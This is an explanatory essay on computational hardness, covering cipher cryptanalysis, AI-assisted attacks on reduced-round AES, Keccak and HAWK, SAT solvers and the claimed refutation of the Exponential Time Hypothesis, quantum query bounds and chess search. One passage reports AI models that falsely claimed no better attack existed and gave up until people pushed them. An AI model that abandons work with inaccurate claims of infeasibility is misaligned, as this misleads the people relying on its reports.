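Cryptographers generally want a function that is one-way. A function f is one-way if a computer can calculate f(x) in polynomial time but every polynomial-time algorithm almost always fails to invert f. Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, the length of x. Almost always failing means that, for every constant c, an algorithm given f(x) for a random x has a probability below 1/n^c of finding any input with the same output, once n is large enough.

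Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. A proof would also settle the most famous open question in computer science, whether P equals NP, that is, whether an efficient procedure can find a solution whenever an efficient procedure can check one. If P equalled NP, an attacker could write "some key beginning with 0 fits this ciphertext" as a logical formula, find out efficiently whether it is true, and go on to the next bit. A 128-bit key would take 128 such questions, just as the dials that click give up one digit at a time. The converse is unknown. P and NP could differ because of rare hard instances while random ones remained easy. (Yanyi Liu and Rafael Pass showed in 2020 that one-way functions exist exactly if a certain problem about short programs is hard on average.)

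The definition describes what happens as n grows, so it does not strictly apply to AES, which has fixed key sizes. The evidence for AES is more than 25 years of failed attacks.

### Attacks on shortened ciphers

Cryptanalysts measure their progress by attacking versions of a cipher with fewer rounds. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best attacks on AES take about 2^16 steps for five rounds, 2^40 for six and 2^99 for seven. The sixth round therefore multiplies the number of steps by about 2^24, and the seventh by about 2^59. The table gives the largest number of rounds for which the survey lists an attack faster than testing every key.

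| Cipher | Key bits | Rounds attacked | Rounds in full | Time of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES-128 | 128 | 7 | 10 | 2^99 |
| ChaCha | 256 | 7 | 20 | 2^148.2 |
| Katan-32 | 80 | 124 | 254 | 2^76 |
| Present-80 | 80 | 29 | 31 | 2^78.9 |
| Simon32/64 | 64 | 23 | 32 | 2^61.8 |
| Speck32/64 | 64 | 14 | 22 | 2^60.6 |
| Skinny-64/64 | 64 | 17 | 32 | 2^61.8 |

A more demanding attack on ChaCha reaches seven and a half rounds. The attack on 29 rounds of Present is only about twice as fast as trying all 2^80 keys and needs the encryption of nearly every possible block, so Present is further from broken than it looks.

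### Neural networks on Speck

In 2019, the cryptographer Aron Gohr tested whether a neural network could find regularities that human analysts had missed in Speck32/64, a small cipher with 32-bit blocks. The network classified pairs of encrypted blocks by whether the original blocks differed in one particular way or were unrelated. Random guessing is right half the time. *A Quantization-Aware Training Based Lightweight Method for Neural Distinguishers* (2026) reports that Gohr's method beat conventional statistics at five to eight rounds of encryption. In Gohr's results, the network's accuracy fell quickly as rounds were added.

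| Rounds | Conventional method | Neural network | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91.1% | 92.9% | 5 |
| 6 | 75.8% | 78.8% | 12 |
| 7 | 59.1% | 61.6% | 74 |
| 8 | 51.2% | 51.4% | 5,100 |

The last column gives the number of pairs at which the network's score would typically be two standard deviations above chance. It equals 1/ε², where ε is the accuracy minus one half.

To recover a key from eleven rounds of Speck, Gohr guessed key material for the final rounds, undid those rounds and gave the result to the network. He had already measured how the network's average output depends on which bits of a guess are wrong, so each failed guess helped him choose the next. His attack took about 2^38 encryptions, compared with 2^46 for the best earlier one. Later neural attacks needed about 2^43 for twelve rounds and 2^51 for thirteen. The fourteen-round attack in the first table, which is conventional,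 needs about one eleventh as many encryptions as trying every key.

Newer networks have gone further on similar ciphers. *Enhancing Deep Learning-Based Rotational-XOR Attacks on Lightweight Block Ciphers Simon32/64 and Simeck32/64* (2025) reports networks that recognise the output of 14 rounds of Simon32/64, three more than before, and 17 rounds of Simeck32/64, two more than before. Both ciphers have 32 rounds. These attacks also assume the attacker can obtain encryptions under two keys with a known relation, which few real systems allow. According to the survey *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI* (2026), neural distinguishers have not worked on any full-round cipher.

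### Satisfiability solvers on hash functions

A satisfiability solver takes a logical formula and searches for variable values that make it true. When a partial assignment leads to a contradiction, the solver identifies the choices that caused it and never repeats that combination. If a hash function is written as a formula, the solver can rule out many messages at once, provided that contradictions appear before it has fixed most of the variables.

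MD4, a now-obsolete hash function from 1990, has 48 steps. In 2007, researchers used a solver to find preimages for a version cut to 39 steps. Oleg Zaikin reached 43 steps in 2022, after splitting the problem into many smaller formulas. For MD5, MD4's successor, solvers have found preimages for 28 of 64 steps. Collision attacks broke both functions two decades ago, but finding a preimage for the full version of either is still infeasible.

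Language models that use such solvers run into the same limit. In experiments by Fluri and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly worked out that 18 rounds of Simon needed a differential or meet-in-the-middle attack, but each time went back to a satisfiability solver, which did not finish within the time limit.

### AI-assisted attacks in 2026

Language models are more useful when they analyse a cipher's design. In July 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had improved the attack on seven-round AES-128. For each guess of certain key bytes, this type of attack computes part of the cipher from each end and checks whether the two parts match. Mythos found a test that removes one 256-way guess, making the attack 200 to 800 times faster (The Hacker News, *Claude AI Just Cracked a Post-Quantum Test Scheme*, 2026). This reduces the work by 8 to 10 bits, but the attack still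 needs an impractical amount of encrypted data. Aumasson (2026), in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, calls the result noteworthy because new attacks on AES are rare, but thinks it may be more significant that Mythos found nothing stronger.

Attacks on hash functions have gone further. In *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026) used teams of AI agents to attack Keccak, the family behind the SHA-3 standard. Their target was a six-round version with a 160-bit digest, which a public contest had offered since 2011. A collision should take about 2^80 trials, but the agents found one with the work of about 2^49 such trials. They constructed messages whose internal state becomes symmetric after three rounds, and some of that symmetry survives the next two. The state that determines the digest then varies in only 101 dimensions instead of over all 160 bits, so a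 collision takes about 2^51 trials, each requiring less computation than a full hash. The full version of this function has 22 rounds.

Most of the project's claims come from its own preview, but the two colliding messages are public and anyone can check them quickly. Preimages were much harder to find than collisions. The agents solved only a two-round preimage challenge within the contest's rules, and others had already solved it. They reached three and five rounds only by using round constants outside the permitted range.

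In both projects, the models at first claimed that no better attack existed. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms*, Mythos wrote that AES was "just genuinely hard" and continued only after a researcher asked for new ideas. The Keccak agents gave up and resumed only after someone told them, falsely, that another team had already succeeded. When people or models conclude that a problem is like guessing a random key, it may be because they haven't looked hard enough for a better method.

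The broadest test so far agrees with the results on single ciphers. Fluri and colleagues gave five models 142 schemes without a known practical attack, each at full strength and in three weakened versions. Claude Mythos 5, the strongest model, found genuine cryptanalytic attacks on 38 schemes in their weakest versions, about eight in their least weakened versions, and two at full strength. One of those two was SpoC, an encryption scheme that skips a scrambling step when the message is empty, which lets an attacker recover the key after two queries. The model had limited time for each scheme, so its failures are only weak evidence that the rest are secure.

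### Factoring

Some widely used cryptography relies on problems with far more structure. RSA encryption is secure only if nobody can find the two primes whose product is a public number N. Trial division tests possible factors one by one, up to √N. For a 2,048-bit N, that means up to 2^1024 candidates, far more than the number of 256-bit keys.

Faster factoring methods combine the results of failed attempts. For N = 1649, dividing 41² by N leaves a remainder of 32, and dividing 43² by N leaves 200. Neither remainder is a square, so neither attempt succeeds alone, but their product is a square, since 32 × 200 = 6400 = 80². Dividing 41 × 43 by N leaves 114, so 114² and 80² leave the same remainder when divided by N. N therefore divides 114² − 80² = (114 − 80)(114 + 80) = 34 × 194. The greatest common divisor of 34 and 1649 is 17, which gives 1649 = 17 × 97.

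The number field sieve, the fastest known classical method for large numbers, collects millions of such relations. Its running time is roughly

exp(1.92 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3)),

which comes to about 2^117 for 2,048 bits. In 2020 a team used it to factor a number of 829 bits with about 2,700 years of processor time, where trial division would have faced up to 2^414 candidates. NIST therefore recommends RSA keys of 3,072 bits to match the security of a 128-bit AES key.

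Newer designs can also have undiscovered algebraic structure. HAWK is a signature scheme based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Mythos found a symmetry of its lattice that earlier analysts had missed. According to The Hacker News, this cut the estimated work of breaking HAWK-256, a small version intended as a challenge, from 2^64 to 2^38, and Anthropic's program recovers a working key in under four hours on a 96-core server. The larger versions lost many bits of security but are still impractical to break. Anthropic says in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) that neither this attack nor the one on AES affects any production system.

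### One silent test in a program

A mostly easy search can still contain one test that is like guessing a key. Fuzzers look for bugs in software by feeding it altered inputs. Many keep any input that reaches new code and alter it further, so partial progress accumulates. Suppose a program continues only if four bytes of the input equal a particular constant. The program rejects an input with three correct bytes just as it rejects one with none, so the fuzzer may need 2^32 trials, which would take about 50 days at a thousand trials a second.

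A compiler can replace the comparison with four one-byte comparisons without changing what the program does. A correct first byte now leads to new code, so the fuzzer keeps that input and moves on to the second byte. Trying every value of each byte in turn takes at most 4 × 2^8 = 1,024 trials, or about a second.

The same change would not help if the program compared a good 32-bit hash of the input with the constant. The hash might match the constant's first byte, but altering the input to fix the second byte would scramble the first, so matching all four would still take about 2^32 trials. Splitting the test helps only if the searcher can change one part of the answer without changing the others.

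### Quantum speed-ups and structure

The sharpest known contrast between factoring and key search is on quantum computers. Shor's algorithm factors numbers in polynomial time by finding the period of a repeating sequence. Bennett, Bernstein, Brassard and Vazirani proved in 1997 that no quantum algorithm can search an unordered list of N items in substantially fewer steps than Grover's algorithm, which takes about √N.

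Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis proposed a general explanation. They count an algorithm's queries, the number of times it looks at a bit of a hidden input string. Shor's speed-up depends on a promise that the input repeats, which almost no strings do. Aaronson and Ambainis conjectured that without such a promise, a classical algorithm can, on most inputs, estimate a quantum algorithm's probability of answering yes using at most polynomially more queries.

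They reduced this to a statement about polynomials. If a quantum algorithm makes T queries, its probability p of answering yes is a polynomial of degree at most 2T in the input bits. The influence of bit i is

Inf_i = average of (p(X) − p(X with bit i flipped))²

over all inputs X. The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture states that if p has degree d and variance v, some bit has an influence of at least a fixed power of v/d. A classical algorithm can then look at the most influential bit, fix its value and repeat until p hardly varies. The influences add up to at most 2T, and each query uses up part of that total, so the process soon ends on most inputs.

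*A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (Turturean, 2026) shows that in any bounded polynomial of degree d and variance v, some bit has influence of at least (v/d)^7. Earlier bounds for general polynomials shrank exponentially with the degree. With the new bound, a classical algorithm can estimate the acceptance probability of a T-query quantum algorithm to within ε on all but a fraction δ of inputs, using at most (4T)^8 ε^-14 δ^-8 queries. This number is polynomial in T, which rules out exponential quantum speed-ups in query count on most inputs. The simulation isn't practical, however, because the limit is about 7 × 10^34 classical queries for ten quantum queries and ε = δ = 0.1.

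Instances of an unreleased Anthropic model produced the mathematics. Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, has verified the theorem about polynomials, but the consequence for quantum algorithms also relies on the 2014 paper by Aaronson and Ambainis. Aaronson (2019), in *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*, welcomed an earlier proof that its authors later withdrew, so caution is natural. The new proof has stronger support. Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026), in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, worked through the argument and published a simpler version with weaker exponents. Huffstutler, Miloschewsky and Podder (2026), in *A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework*, proved the result a different way and reproved the one inequality they needed from Turturean.

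The theorem applies to yes-or-no questions, and its counterpart for search problems is false. As Blanc and colleagues note, Takashi Yamakawa and Mark Zhandry found a search problem about a random function for which a quantum algorithm needs exponentially fewer queries than any classical one. Solutions to that problem must belong to a particular error-correcting code, which supplies structure that the function lacks. The theorem also does not cover a list with exactly one right key, since only N of the 2^N possible strings contain a single 1, but the 1997 bound does. Both results concern only the number of key tests needed, so neither rules out a quantum attack that exploits the internal design of AES.

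## Boolean satisfiability and the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Engineers use satisfiability solvers mostly on problems that have nothing to do with hash functions, such as checking processor designs or planning deliveries. The standard form of these problems is 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which joins at most three variables or their negations by "or". The task is to find an assignment, a value of true or false for every variable, that makes all the clauses true. Here is a formula with four variables and six clauses:

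(a or b or c), (not a or not b or c), (not b or not c or d), (not b or not c or not d), (not a or b or d), (b or c or not d).

Each clause excludes two of the sixteen assignments. The first excludes the two in which a, b and c are all false. Five assignments satisfy the whole formula, including the one in which only b is false. A formula with 256 variables has as many assignments as there are 256-bit keys, but a searcher can often reject an assignment before completing it. For example, setting a, b and c to false violates the first clause whatever the value of d.

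Many practical problems turn into formulas of this kind. In a timetable, one variable can stand for "class 7 is in room 2 at nine o'clock", and a clause forbids two classes from being there at once. A planner adds a copy of its variables for every time step, with clauses that describe what each action changes. To verify a circuit, an engineer writes a formula that is true if some input produces a wrong output. If no assignment satisfies it, the circuit has no such error. The usual translation is the Tseitin encoding, which *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) also uses. It adds one variable for each gate's output. For a gate z that computes "x or y", the clauses are (not x or z), (not y or z) and (x or y or not z).

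This flexibility extends to every problem in NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions can be checked in polynomial time. A problem is NP-complete if it belongs to NP and every other problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time. Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that satisfiability is NP-complete, and 3-SAT is too. A polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT would therefore give one for every problem in NP. But NP-completeness describes the worst case, and many formulas that people want to solve are much easier.

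### Learning a clause from each conflict

A solver that only sets the variables one by one and goes back whenever a clause becomes false might run into the same dead end many times. Since the late 1990s, solvers have avoided this with conflict-driven clause learning.

Suppose a solver working on the formula above guesses that a is true and then that b is true. The clause (not a or not b or c) forces c to be true, and (not b or not c or d) then forces d to be true. This makes (not b or not c or not d) false, so the guesses conflict. The solver traces the forced values back to their causes. Since d followed from b and c, and c followed from a and b, the guesses about a and b alone caused the conflict. The solver adds the clause (not a or not b) to the formula, withdraws its guess about b and keeps a true. The new clause forces b to be false, the remaining clauses then force d and c to be true,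 and every clause holds.

The learned clause excludes a quarter of all assignments, even if the formula has a million variables. Solvers handle many industrial formulas of that size in this way, partly because a few variables often determine the rest. In 2003, Ryan Williams, Carla Gomes and Bart Selman called a set of variables a "backdoor" if giving them the right values lets a fast procedure solve the rest of the formula. A logistics formula they examined had 6,783 variables and a backdoor of only 12. Twelve variables have 4,096 possible settings, while the whole formula has about 10^2042. Because there are about 10^37 ways to choose twelve variables, the solver picks them using rules of thumb, such as preferring variables that appeared in recent conflicts.

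Clause learning can also fail on formulas that people find trivial. Every learned clause comes from combining existing clauses by a single rule, which derives (A or B) from (A or x) and (B or not x). Armin Haken proved in 1985 that this rule needs exponentially many steps to show that n + 1 pigeons cannot fit into n holes with at most one pigeon per hole.

### Random formulas near the threshold

In a random formula, each clause contains three variables chosen at random, and each of them is negated with probability 1/2. A given assignment satisfies such a clause with probability 7/8. For n variables and m clauses, the mean number of satisfying assignments is therefore

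2^n × (7/8)^m,

which falls below 1 when m/n exceeds ln 2/ln(8/7), or about 5.19. Large random formulas actually stop having solutions at a ratio of about 4.27, a value that physicists calculated and nobody has fully proved. The mean is misleading because a few formulas have an enormous number of solutions. With 500 variables and a ratio of 4.27, it is about 5 × 10^26, yet a large share of such formulas have no solution at all.

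Solving times peak near this threshold. Formulas with lower ratios usually have many solutions, and those with higher ratios lead to contradictions sooner. Near the peak, solvers that can prove a formula has no solution can handle only several hundred variables, far fewer than many industrial formulas contain. A random formula has no modules and no small backdoor, because any large group of variables shares many clauses with the rest. Conflicts therefore involve many guesses, which makes the learned clauses long, and a clause with 50 variables excludes only one assignment in 2^50. In 1988 Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved that, for random formulas above the threshold, proofs that no solution exists are almost always exponentially long if they use only the rule behind clause learning.

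Random formulas that have solutions are easier. Survey propagation, a method from statistical physics that passes estimates between clauses and variables, solves formulas with a million variables and 4.2 clauses per variable. It fails in a narrow band of clause-to-variable ratios just below the satisfiability threshold.

### The overlap gap property

One explanation for this failure is how solutions are arranged. The overlap of two assignments is the fraction of variables on which they agree. A formula has the overlap gap property if no two solutions have an overlap within some intermediate interval. For example, if the interval were 70 to 90 per cent, any two solutions would agree on either more than 90 per cent of the variables or less than 70 per cent.

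David Gamarnik and Madhu Sudan showed how such a gap makes a broad family of algorithms fail. These algorithms are stable, meaning that replacing one clause changes only a few variables in the answer. The argument begins with a random formula, whose clauses are replaced one at a time until the formula is unrelated to the original. The algorithm runs on the first formula and again after each replacement. Its answers at first agree with the first answer on nearly all variables, but the last should agree on only about half, because it solves an unrelated formula. Each replacement changes the answer only slightly, so at some point the overlap with the first answer must fall inside the gap. If the gap also holds between solutions of different formulas in the sequence, no two solutions can have that overlap, so the algorithm must have failed on at least one formula.

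In 2021, Guy Bresler and Brice Huang used a more elaborate version of this argument for random formulas with k variables per clause, for large k. Solutions exist up to about 2^k ln 2 clauses per variable. A known algorithm finds them up to about 2^k (ln k)/k, and they showed that every algorithm in a large class of stable algorithms fails beyond about five times that ratio.

Nobody has proved a matching result for clauses of three variables, and the argument does not rule out unstable algorithms. For example, suppose each clause states that an odd number of its three variables are true. Random systems of this kind can also have an overlap gap, but Gaussian elimination solves them in polynomial time because each clause is a linear equation. Elimination is not stable, since replacing one equation can change the whole solution. The gap therefore explains why many related methods fail together,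 but it does not show that an entirely different method would fail.

### What the hypothesis claimed

These results concern particular methods, but a more general question is how quickly any algorithm could solve the hardest 3-SAT formulas. Testing every assignment of n variables takes about 2^n steps. In 1985, Monien and Speckenmeyer published a faster algorithm whose time grows as 1.618^n, according to *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* by the consultant John D. Cook (2026). The best general algorithms before 2026 needed about 1.307^n steps, or 2^(0.386n). For 100 variables, that is about 4 × 10^11 steps instead of 10^30, ignoring smaller factors.

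Each improvement reduced the constant in front of n. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), according to which this constant cannot be made arbitrarily small. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) gives the exact form: there is a constant c > 0 such that no deterministic algorithm solves 3-SAT in time

2^(cn) × L^O(1),

where L is the length of the formula and L^O(1) is any polynomial in L. AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* describes the hypothesis as meaning that computers can solve some problems only by trying nearly every answer. That is too strong, since the 1.307^n algorithms already avoided almost all of them and were compatible with ETH.

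On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of its models had refuted the hypothesis. GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* reports that both models had reached a proof on the same day, 16 October. OpenAI's preprint is *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* and Anthropic's is *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. According to Brunner and colleagues, both algorithms even count all the solutions, in time

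2^O(n log log n/√log n).

The O stands for an unspecified constant factor. Whatever its value, the running time eventually falls below 2^(cn) for every positive c, because log log n/√log n tends to zero as n grows. For formulas with a bounded number of clauses per variable, OpenAI's bound improves to 2^O(n/√log n).

### How the new algorithms work

*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains one of OpenAI's two methods with a small example. If the variables fell into two groups that shared no clauses, a program could count the solutions of each group separately and multiply the counts. The total work would be the sum of the work for each group, rather than the product, as with the lock that clicks. Hard formulas do not split this way, so the method gradually changes the formula until it splits.

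The formula (a or b) and (b or c) has five solutions, and its two clauses share the variable b. In the second clause only, we replace b with the mixture (1 − T)b + Tc, where T is an adjustable number. We score each clause 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, extend the scores to mixtures by ordinary algebra, multiply the two scores for each assignment, and add the products. The total is 5 − 2T. At T = 1, the second clause contains only c, so the clauses share no variables and we can count their solutions separately. The first has three and the second has one, which gives a total of 3 × 1 = 3. The total changes along a straight line with slope −2, so following the line from T = 1 back to T = 0 gives 5, the original number of solutions.

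In a large formula, the total is a polynomial of high degree, and the program has to compute its value and several rates of change at many settings of T. Because the program cannot cut every link between groups at once, it lets each group affect the others only through a few summaries, such as its number of true variables, and tries every combination of those summaries. Smaller groups require more summaries, and using fewer settings of T requires more rates of change. OpenAI's construction balances these amounts of work so that all of them grow more slowly than 2^(cn) for any fixed c.

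Anthropic's algorithm uses a network of tables, and OpenAI proved its sharpest bound with a different network method. As Majdoddin (2026) explains in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, the Anthropic algorithm splits the problem into K tables, where each pair shares a string of bits that must match. It rewrites the matching conditions as a sum of terms, some with minus signs, each quick to evaluate, then merges groups of tables and repeats. Each level of this recursion squares the number of tables the algorithm can handle and multiplies the exponent per shared bit by about 1/√2. Squaring K doubles log K, so the exponent falls as 1/√log K. This produces the square root in the running time and explains why the saving grows so slowly.

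### The state of the review

Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams, now at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, are helping organise an independent review. GeekWeek reports that academics criticised OpenAI for choosing its own reviewers. But the three are not obvious supporters of the claim. Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed the hypothesis, though Williams had publicly doubted it for years.

Both companies report that Lean has checked their proofs. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* adds that OpenAI's formalisation confirms a slightly weaker time bound than the one in its paper, but that this bound still refutes ETH. Lean rules out gaps in the reasoning, so the remaining risk is that the formal statement, including its definition of running time, does not match the intended claim.

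Other researchers have produced versions of the argument. On the day of the announcement, Shiva Kintali posted a simplified account of OpenAI's proof, which gives a separate algorithm running in time 2^(εn) for each fixed ε > 0. This is enough to refute ETH in its original form but does not provide a single algorithm whose exponent shrinks relative to n as n grows. On 28 November, Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* reported an 18-page alternative by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass, who describe it as elementary and self-contained. They credit themselves with the main ideas and acknowledge extensive use of ChatGPT.

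Brunner and colleagues, writing in November, treat ETH as false but cite no finding from the organised review. Two companies' proofs, formal checks and a shorter proof by specialists make the result unlikely to be overturned, even without a published verdict.

### When the new bounds begin to help

The stated running time omits a constant that determines whether the algorithm is useful at any realistic size. Dias and Lima calculate that if the hidden constant in OpenAI's general bound were 2, the bound would beat testing all 2^n assignments only beyond about 10^32 variables. If the constant were 10, the crossover would be at about 10^3517 variables. They then traced the constants through the proof for formulas with few clauses per variable. The proof guarantees a gain over exhaustive search only if the number of variables and clauses together has more than a billion binary digits, which would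 make the formula too long to write down.

Majdoddin did the same for Anthropic's algorithm, comparing it with the best earlier algorithms, and then tightened several steps. The sizes below are estimates from the largest term of the bound.

| Type of formula | Crossover as published | After Majdoddin's changes |
|---|---|---|
| One clause per variable, counting solutions | 2^33,858 clauses | 2^420 clauses |
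| General 3-SAT | 2^(2.2 × 10^12) variables | 2^(8.6 × 10^9) variables |

These calculations come from recent preprints, and Majdoddin wrote his with extensive help from Claude models. Tulsyan reached the same figure of 2^33,858 in a separate note. Majdoddin also estimates that, even with better constants, no algorithm in the family that contains Anthropic's recursion can gain on general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables. OpenAI's algorithm is outside that family, but its published constants are worse.

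### The hypotheses that remain

Hundreds of papers had used ETH to show that other problems have no fast algorithms. Brunner and colleagues found that most of these results need only a small change. They return to the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990, and prove that it is equivalent to saying that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(n^(1−ε)) for any constant ε > 0. The new algorithms do not contradict this hypothesis, because n log log n/√log n exceeds n^(1−ε) for every such ε once n is large enough. For example, ETH ruled out finding a route that visits every point of a planar map once in time 2^o(√n), and the older hypothesis rules out doing so in time 2^(n^(1/2−ε)).

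Whether a problem gains from the new algorithms depends partly on how many variables it takes to express. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) notes that the refutation would give subexponential algorithms for finding the largest set of points in a network with no two linked. If the chosen points must instead form a connected network, the natural formula needs on the order of n log n variables, and the extra factor of log n is larger than the √log n that the new algorithms save.

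P versus NP remains open, because a subexponential algorithm can still take far longer than any polynomial. A claimed proof of VP ≠ VNP, the counterpart of P ≠ NP for calculations made of additions and multiplications, appeared in November 2026. If correct, it would show that no polynomial-size sequence of these operations computes the permanent, which has the same formula as the determinant but with every minus sign changed to plus. It would not settle P versus NP.

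### AES as a formula

An attacker can write AES-128 as a 3-SAT formula by fixing a known plaintext block and its ciphertext, leaving the key bits free, and adding a variable for each gate. The cipher uses its byte-substitution table 200 times, including during key expansion. The smallest published circuit for the table has 113 gates, so these lookups take 22,600 gates. Mixing the bytes takes about 3,300 more, and expanding and adding the key takes about 2,700. With the 128 key bits, the formula has about 28,700 variables and 108,000 clauses, or fewer than four clauses per variable.

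For n = 28,700, the natural logarithm is 10.26 and its square root is 3.2. If the hidden constant were 1, the bound for formulas with few clauses per variable would be

2^(28,700/3.2) ≈ 2^9,000,

and the general bound would be about 2^21,000. Trying every key takes 2^128 tests. Even with a constant of 1, the exponent is therefore seventy times too large. The actual constants are much worse. Dias and Lima estimate about 600,000 for random formulas near the threshold.

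The new algorithms speed up a search through all 28,700 variables, but an attacker only needs to search the 128 key bits. Those bits determine every gate's output, so the key is a backdoor of 128 variables. Trying every key takes about 2^128 × 28,600, or 2^143, gate operations, in line with NIST's estimate. For n/√log n to fall to 128, the formula could have only about 306 variables, leaving fewer than 180 gates for the entire cipher.

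*Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (Strassle and Subercaseaux, 2026) extends the savings to any computation that guesses some bits and then checks them, but it has the same limitation. The saving is relative to the length of the whole computation, which for AES includes all the gates as well as the guessed key.

GeekWeek warns that the refutation of ETH could eventually endanger encryption, while NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory* says that it does not directly break existing systems. ETH never guaranteed the security of AES, because it concerned only the hardest formulas as n grows. In AFP's *L'hypothèse de leur vie renversée par une IA ?*, Impagliazzo says the result does not threaten computer security, but that later work might force stronger encryption and expose data encrypted years ago. For AES-128, that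 work would have to reduce the exponent of 128, which the 2026 algorithms offer no way to do.

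## Chess, pruning and solved endgames

Chess programs use alpha-beta pruning, a method from the 1950s that skips moves which cannot affect the decision. This routinely halves the exponent of a search without changing its result. Grover's algorithm would halve the exponent for keys too, but unlike pruning, it needs a quantum computer. Even with the exponent halved, searching a whole game of chess would take far too long, so programs also stop early and estimate who is winning.

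### How Shannon and Tromp counted

Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, used records of master games, in which a player has about 30 legal moves at a typical turn. One move by White and one by Black therefore give about 10^3 possibilities, and 40 such pairs give 10^120 games. A machine that checked a game every microsecond would need about 10^106 years to choose its first move. (Shannon wrote "over 10^90", which is true but modest.)

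For positions, he counted the ways to place all 32 pieces on 64 squares, treating identical pieces as interchangeable:

64!/(32! (8!)² (2!)^6) ≈ 5 × 10^42,

or roughly 10^43. The formula puts pawns on squares they can never reach, and it leaves out every position that follows a capture or a promotion.

Tromp (2025), in *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 * 10^44*, describes a better method, which he used in 2021. He defined a set of 8.7 × 10^45 positions that includes every legal one, and numbered them so that a program can turn any number into its position. He drew two million numbers at random, and for each position, he and his helpers looked for either a game that leads to it or a proof that no game does. About 5.5 per cent were legal, which gives an estimate of (4.82 ± 0.03) × 10^44 legal positions at 95 per cent confidence.

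The method works only if the starting set is small enough. There are 2 × 10^71 ways to fill the board if each square can be empty or hold any piece, and two million samples from those would almost certainly include no legal position.

Most legal chess positions look nothing like those in real games. Daniel Gourion proved that fewer than 4 × 10^37 legal arrangements contain no promoted piece, so all but about one position in several million include promoted queens, rooks, bishops or knights.

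### Alpha-beta pruning

A program that looks ahead should assume the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for it. In one of Shannon's examples, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. Each of the nine resulting positions has a score, and higher scores are better for White. Under the minimax rule, White picks the move whose lowest score is highest. The lowest score for each move below is Shannon's, and the other six scores are made up for illustration.

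| White's move | Scores after Black's three replies | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 3, 5 | 1 |
| B | −7, 2, 4 | −7 |
| C | −6, 0, 8 | −6 |

Suppose the program reads the table from left to right, one row at a time. The three scores for A show that White can secure +1. Black's first reply to B gives −7, so White will never choose B, whatever the other two replies lead to, and the program skips them. The first reply to C rules out C in the same way. The program finds the same move and score after examining five positions instead of nine.

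The saving depends on the order of the search. If the program starts with B, then takes C and A, and reads each row from right to left, it must examine all nine positions. In a deeper tree, the program tracks the score White can already force (alpha) and the score Black can already force (beta), and it abandons a line once its score can no longer fall between them.

Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore analysed the best case in 1975. Suppose that each of d turns offers b choices, with d even, and that the tree's true value is v. The program has to establish that White can get at least v, which takes one good move at each of White's turns but must cover every reply by Black. White's choices are fixed and Black moves d/2 times, so this part involves b^(d/2) final positions. The program must also establish that Black can hold White to v. By the same reasoning, that takes another b^(d/2) final positions.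 The two sets share only the position reached when both sides play their best moves, so the minimum is

2b^(d/2) − 1.

With b = 3 and d = 2, this gives the five positions in the example. Alpha-beta reaches the minimum if it always tries the best move first. With 30 choices and ten turns, it then examines 49 million final positions instead of 5.9 × 10^14. This reduces the effective branching factor from 30 to about √30, or 5.5. If it tries moves in random order, it examines roughly b^(3d/4) final positions, or 10^11.

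Programs can make a good guess at the best move in advance, and a bad guess slows the search without changing its result. They search one turn deep, then two, then three, each time starting with the move that came out best in the previous search. They also try captures early.

For the whole game, perfect move ordering would reduce Shannon's estimate of 10^120 possible games to about 10^60 positions to search. At half a billion positions a second, that search would still take more than 10^43 years.

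### What engines add

Chess programs, called engines, therefore stop the search after some number of moves and score the position with an evaluation function. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) traces this combination of search and evaluation from a design by Alan Turing to Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Shannon's formula counted 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. It subtracted half a point for each weak pawn and added a tenth of a point for each legal move. Stockfish, usually considered the strongest engine, now scores positions with a small neural network instead. According to its developers, the network's scores feed into an alpha-beta search.

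Shannon saw that such formulas work only in quiet positions. If White has just captured a queen and Black is about to recapture, counting pieces makes White appear to have a large lead. Engines therefore continue each line until the captures are over.

Engines also save work by storing positions they have already searched, since three unrelated moves by each side can be played in 3! × 3! = 36 orders that all lead to the same position.

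Engines save even more work by searching moves that look poor less deeply, returning to them only if the shallow search gives a surprising result. An engine may also test what happens if a player passes. If that player is still winning after the opponent's free move, the engine drops the line on the assumption that a real move would win too. This test fails in positions where every legal move makes things worse. Unlike alpha-beta, both shortcuts can miss the best move.

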